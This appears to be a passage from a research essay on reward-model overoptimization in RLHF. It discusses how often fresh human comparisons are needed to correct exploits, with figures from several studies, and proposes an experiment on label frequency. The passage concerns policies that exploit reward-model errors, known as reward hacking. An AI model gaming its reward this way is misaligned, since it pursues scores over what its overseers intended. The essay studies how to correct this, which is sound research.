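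The time available to correct an exploit depends on how badly the reward model overrates it. Under the ideal reweighting, an exploit that scores 0.1 points above all other responses takes 24 units of *t* to grow that much, while one that scores 1 point above takes 2.4. An error ten times as large therefore requires labels ten times as often. The total number of labels needed also depends on how many exploits there are and whether correcting one helps with others, which Gleave and Greenblatt disagreed about.

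Published figures give little guidance on the rate of fresh feedback a developer would need. Wolf and colleagues used one new comparison for every six PPO steps, and some overoptimization remained. Gauthier and colleagues used four for every policy update in their language-model experiment. These rates are not comparable, because one update can change a policy much more than another. Both studies also used models as labellers. Llama 2's total works out to more than 200,000 human comparisons per version, but Meta was trying to build a good model, not find the minimum needed.

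None of these experiments varied how often labels arrived while holding their total number fixed. Researchers could do this in Wolf and colleagues' setup by splitting the same 4,000 comparisons into 4 rounds of 1,000 in one run and 40 rounds of 100 in another. If Greenblatt is right, the 40-round policy should be able to continue from its own last checkpoint without the decline Wolf and colleagues saw. Using human labellers would also test whether people recognise the exploits, which an experiment with a gold reward model cannot do.
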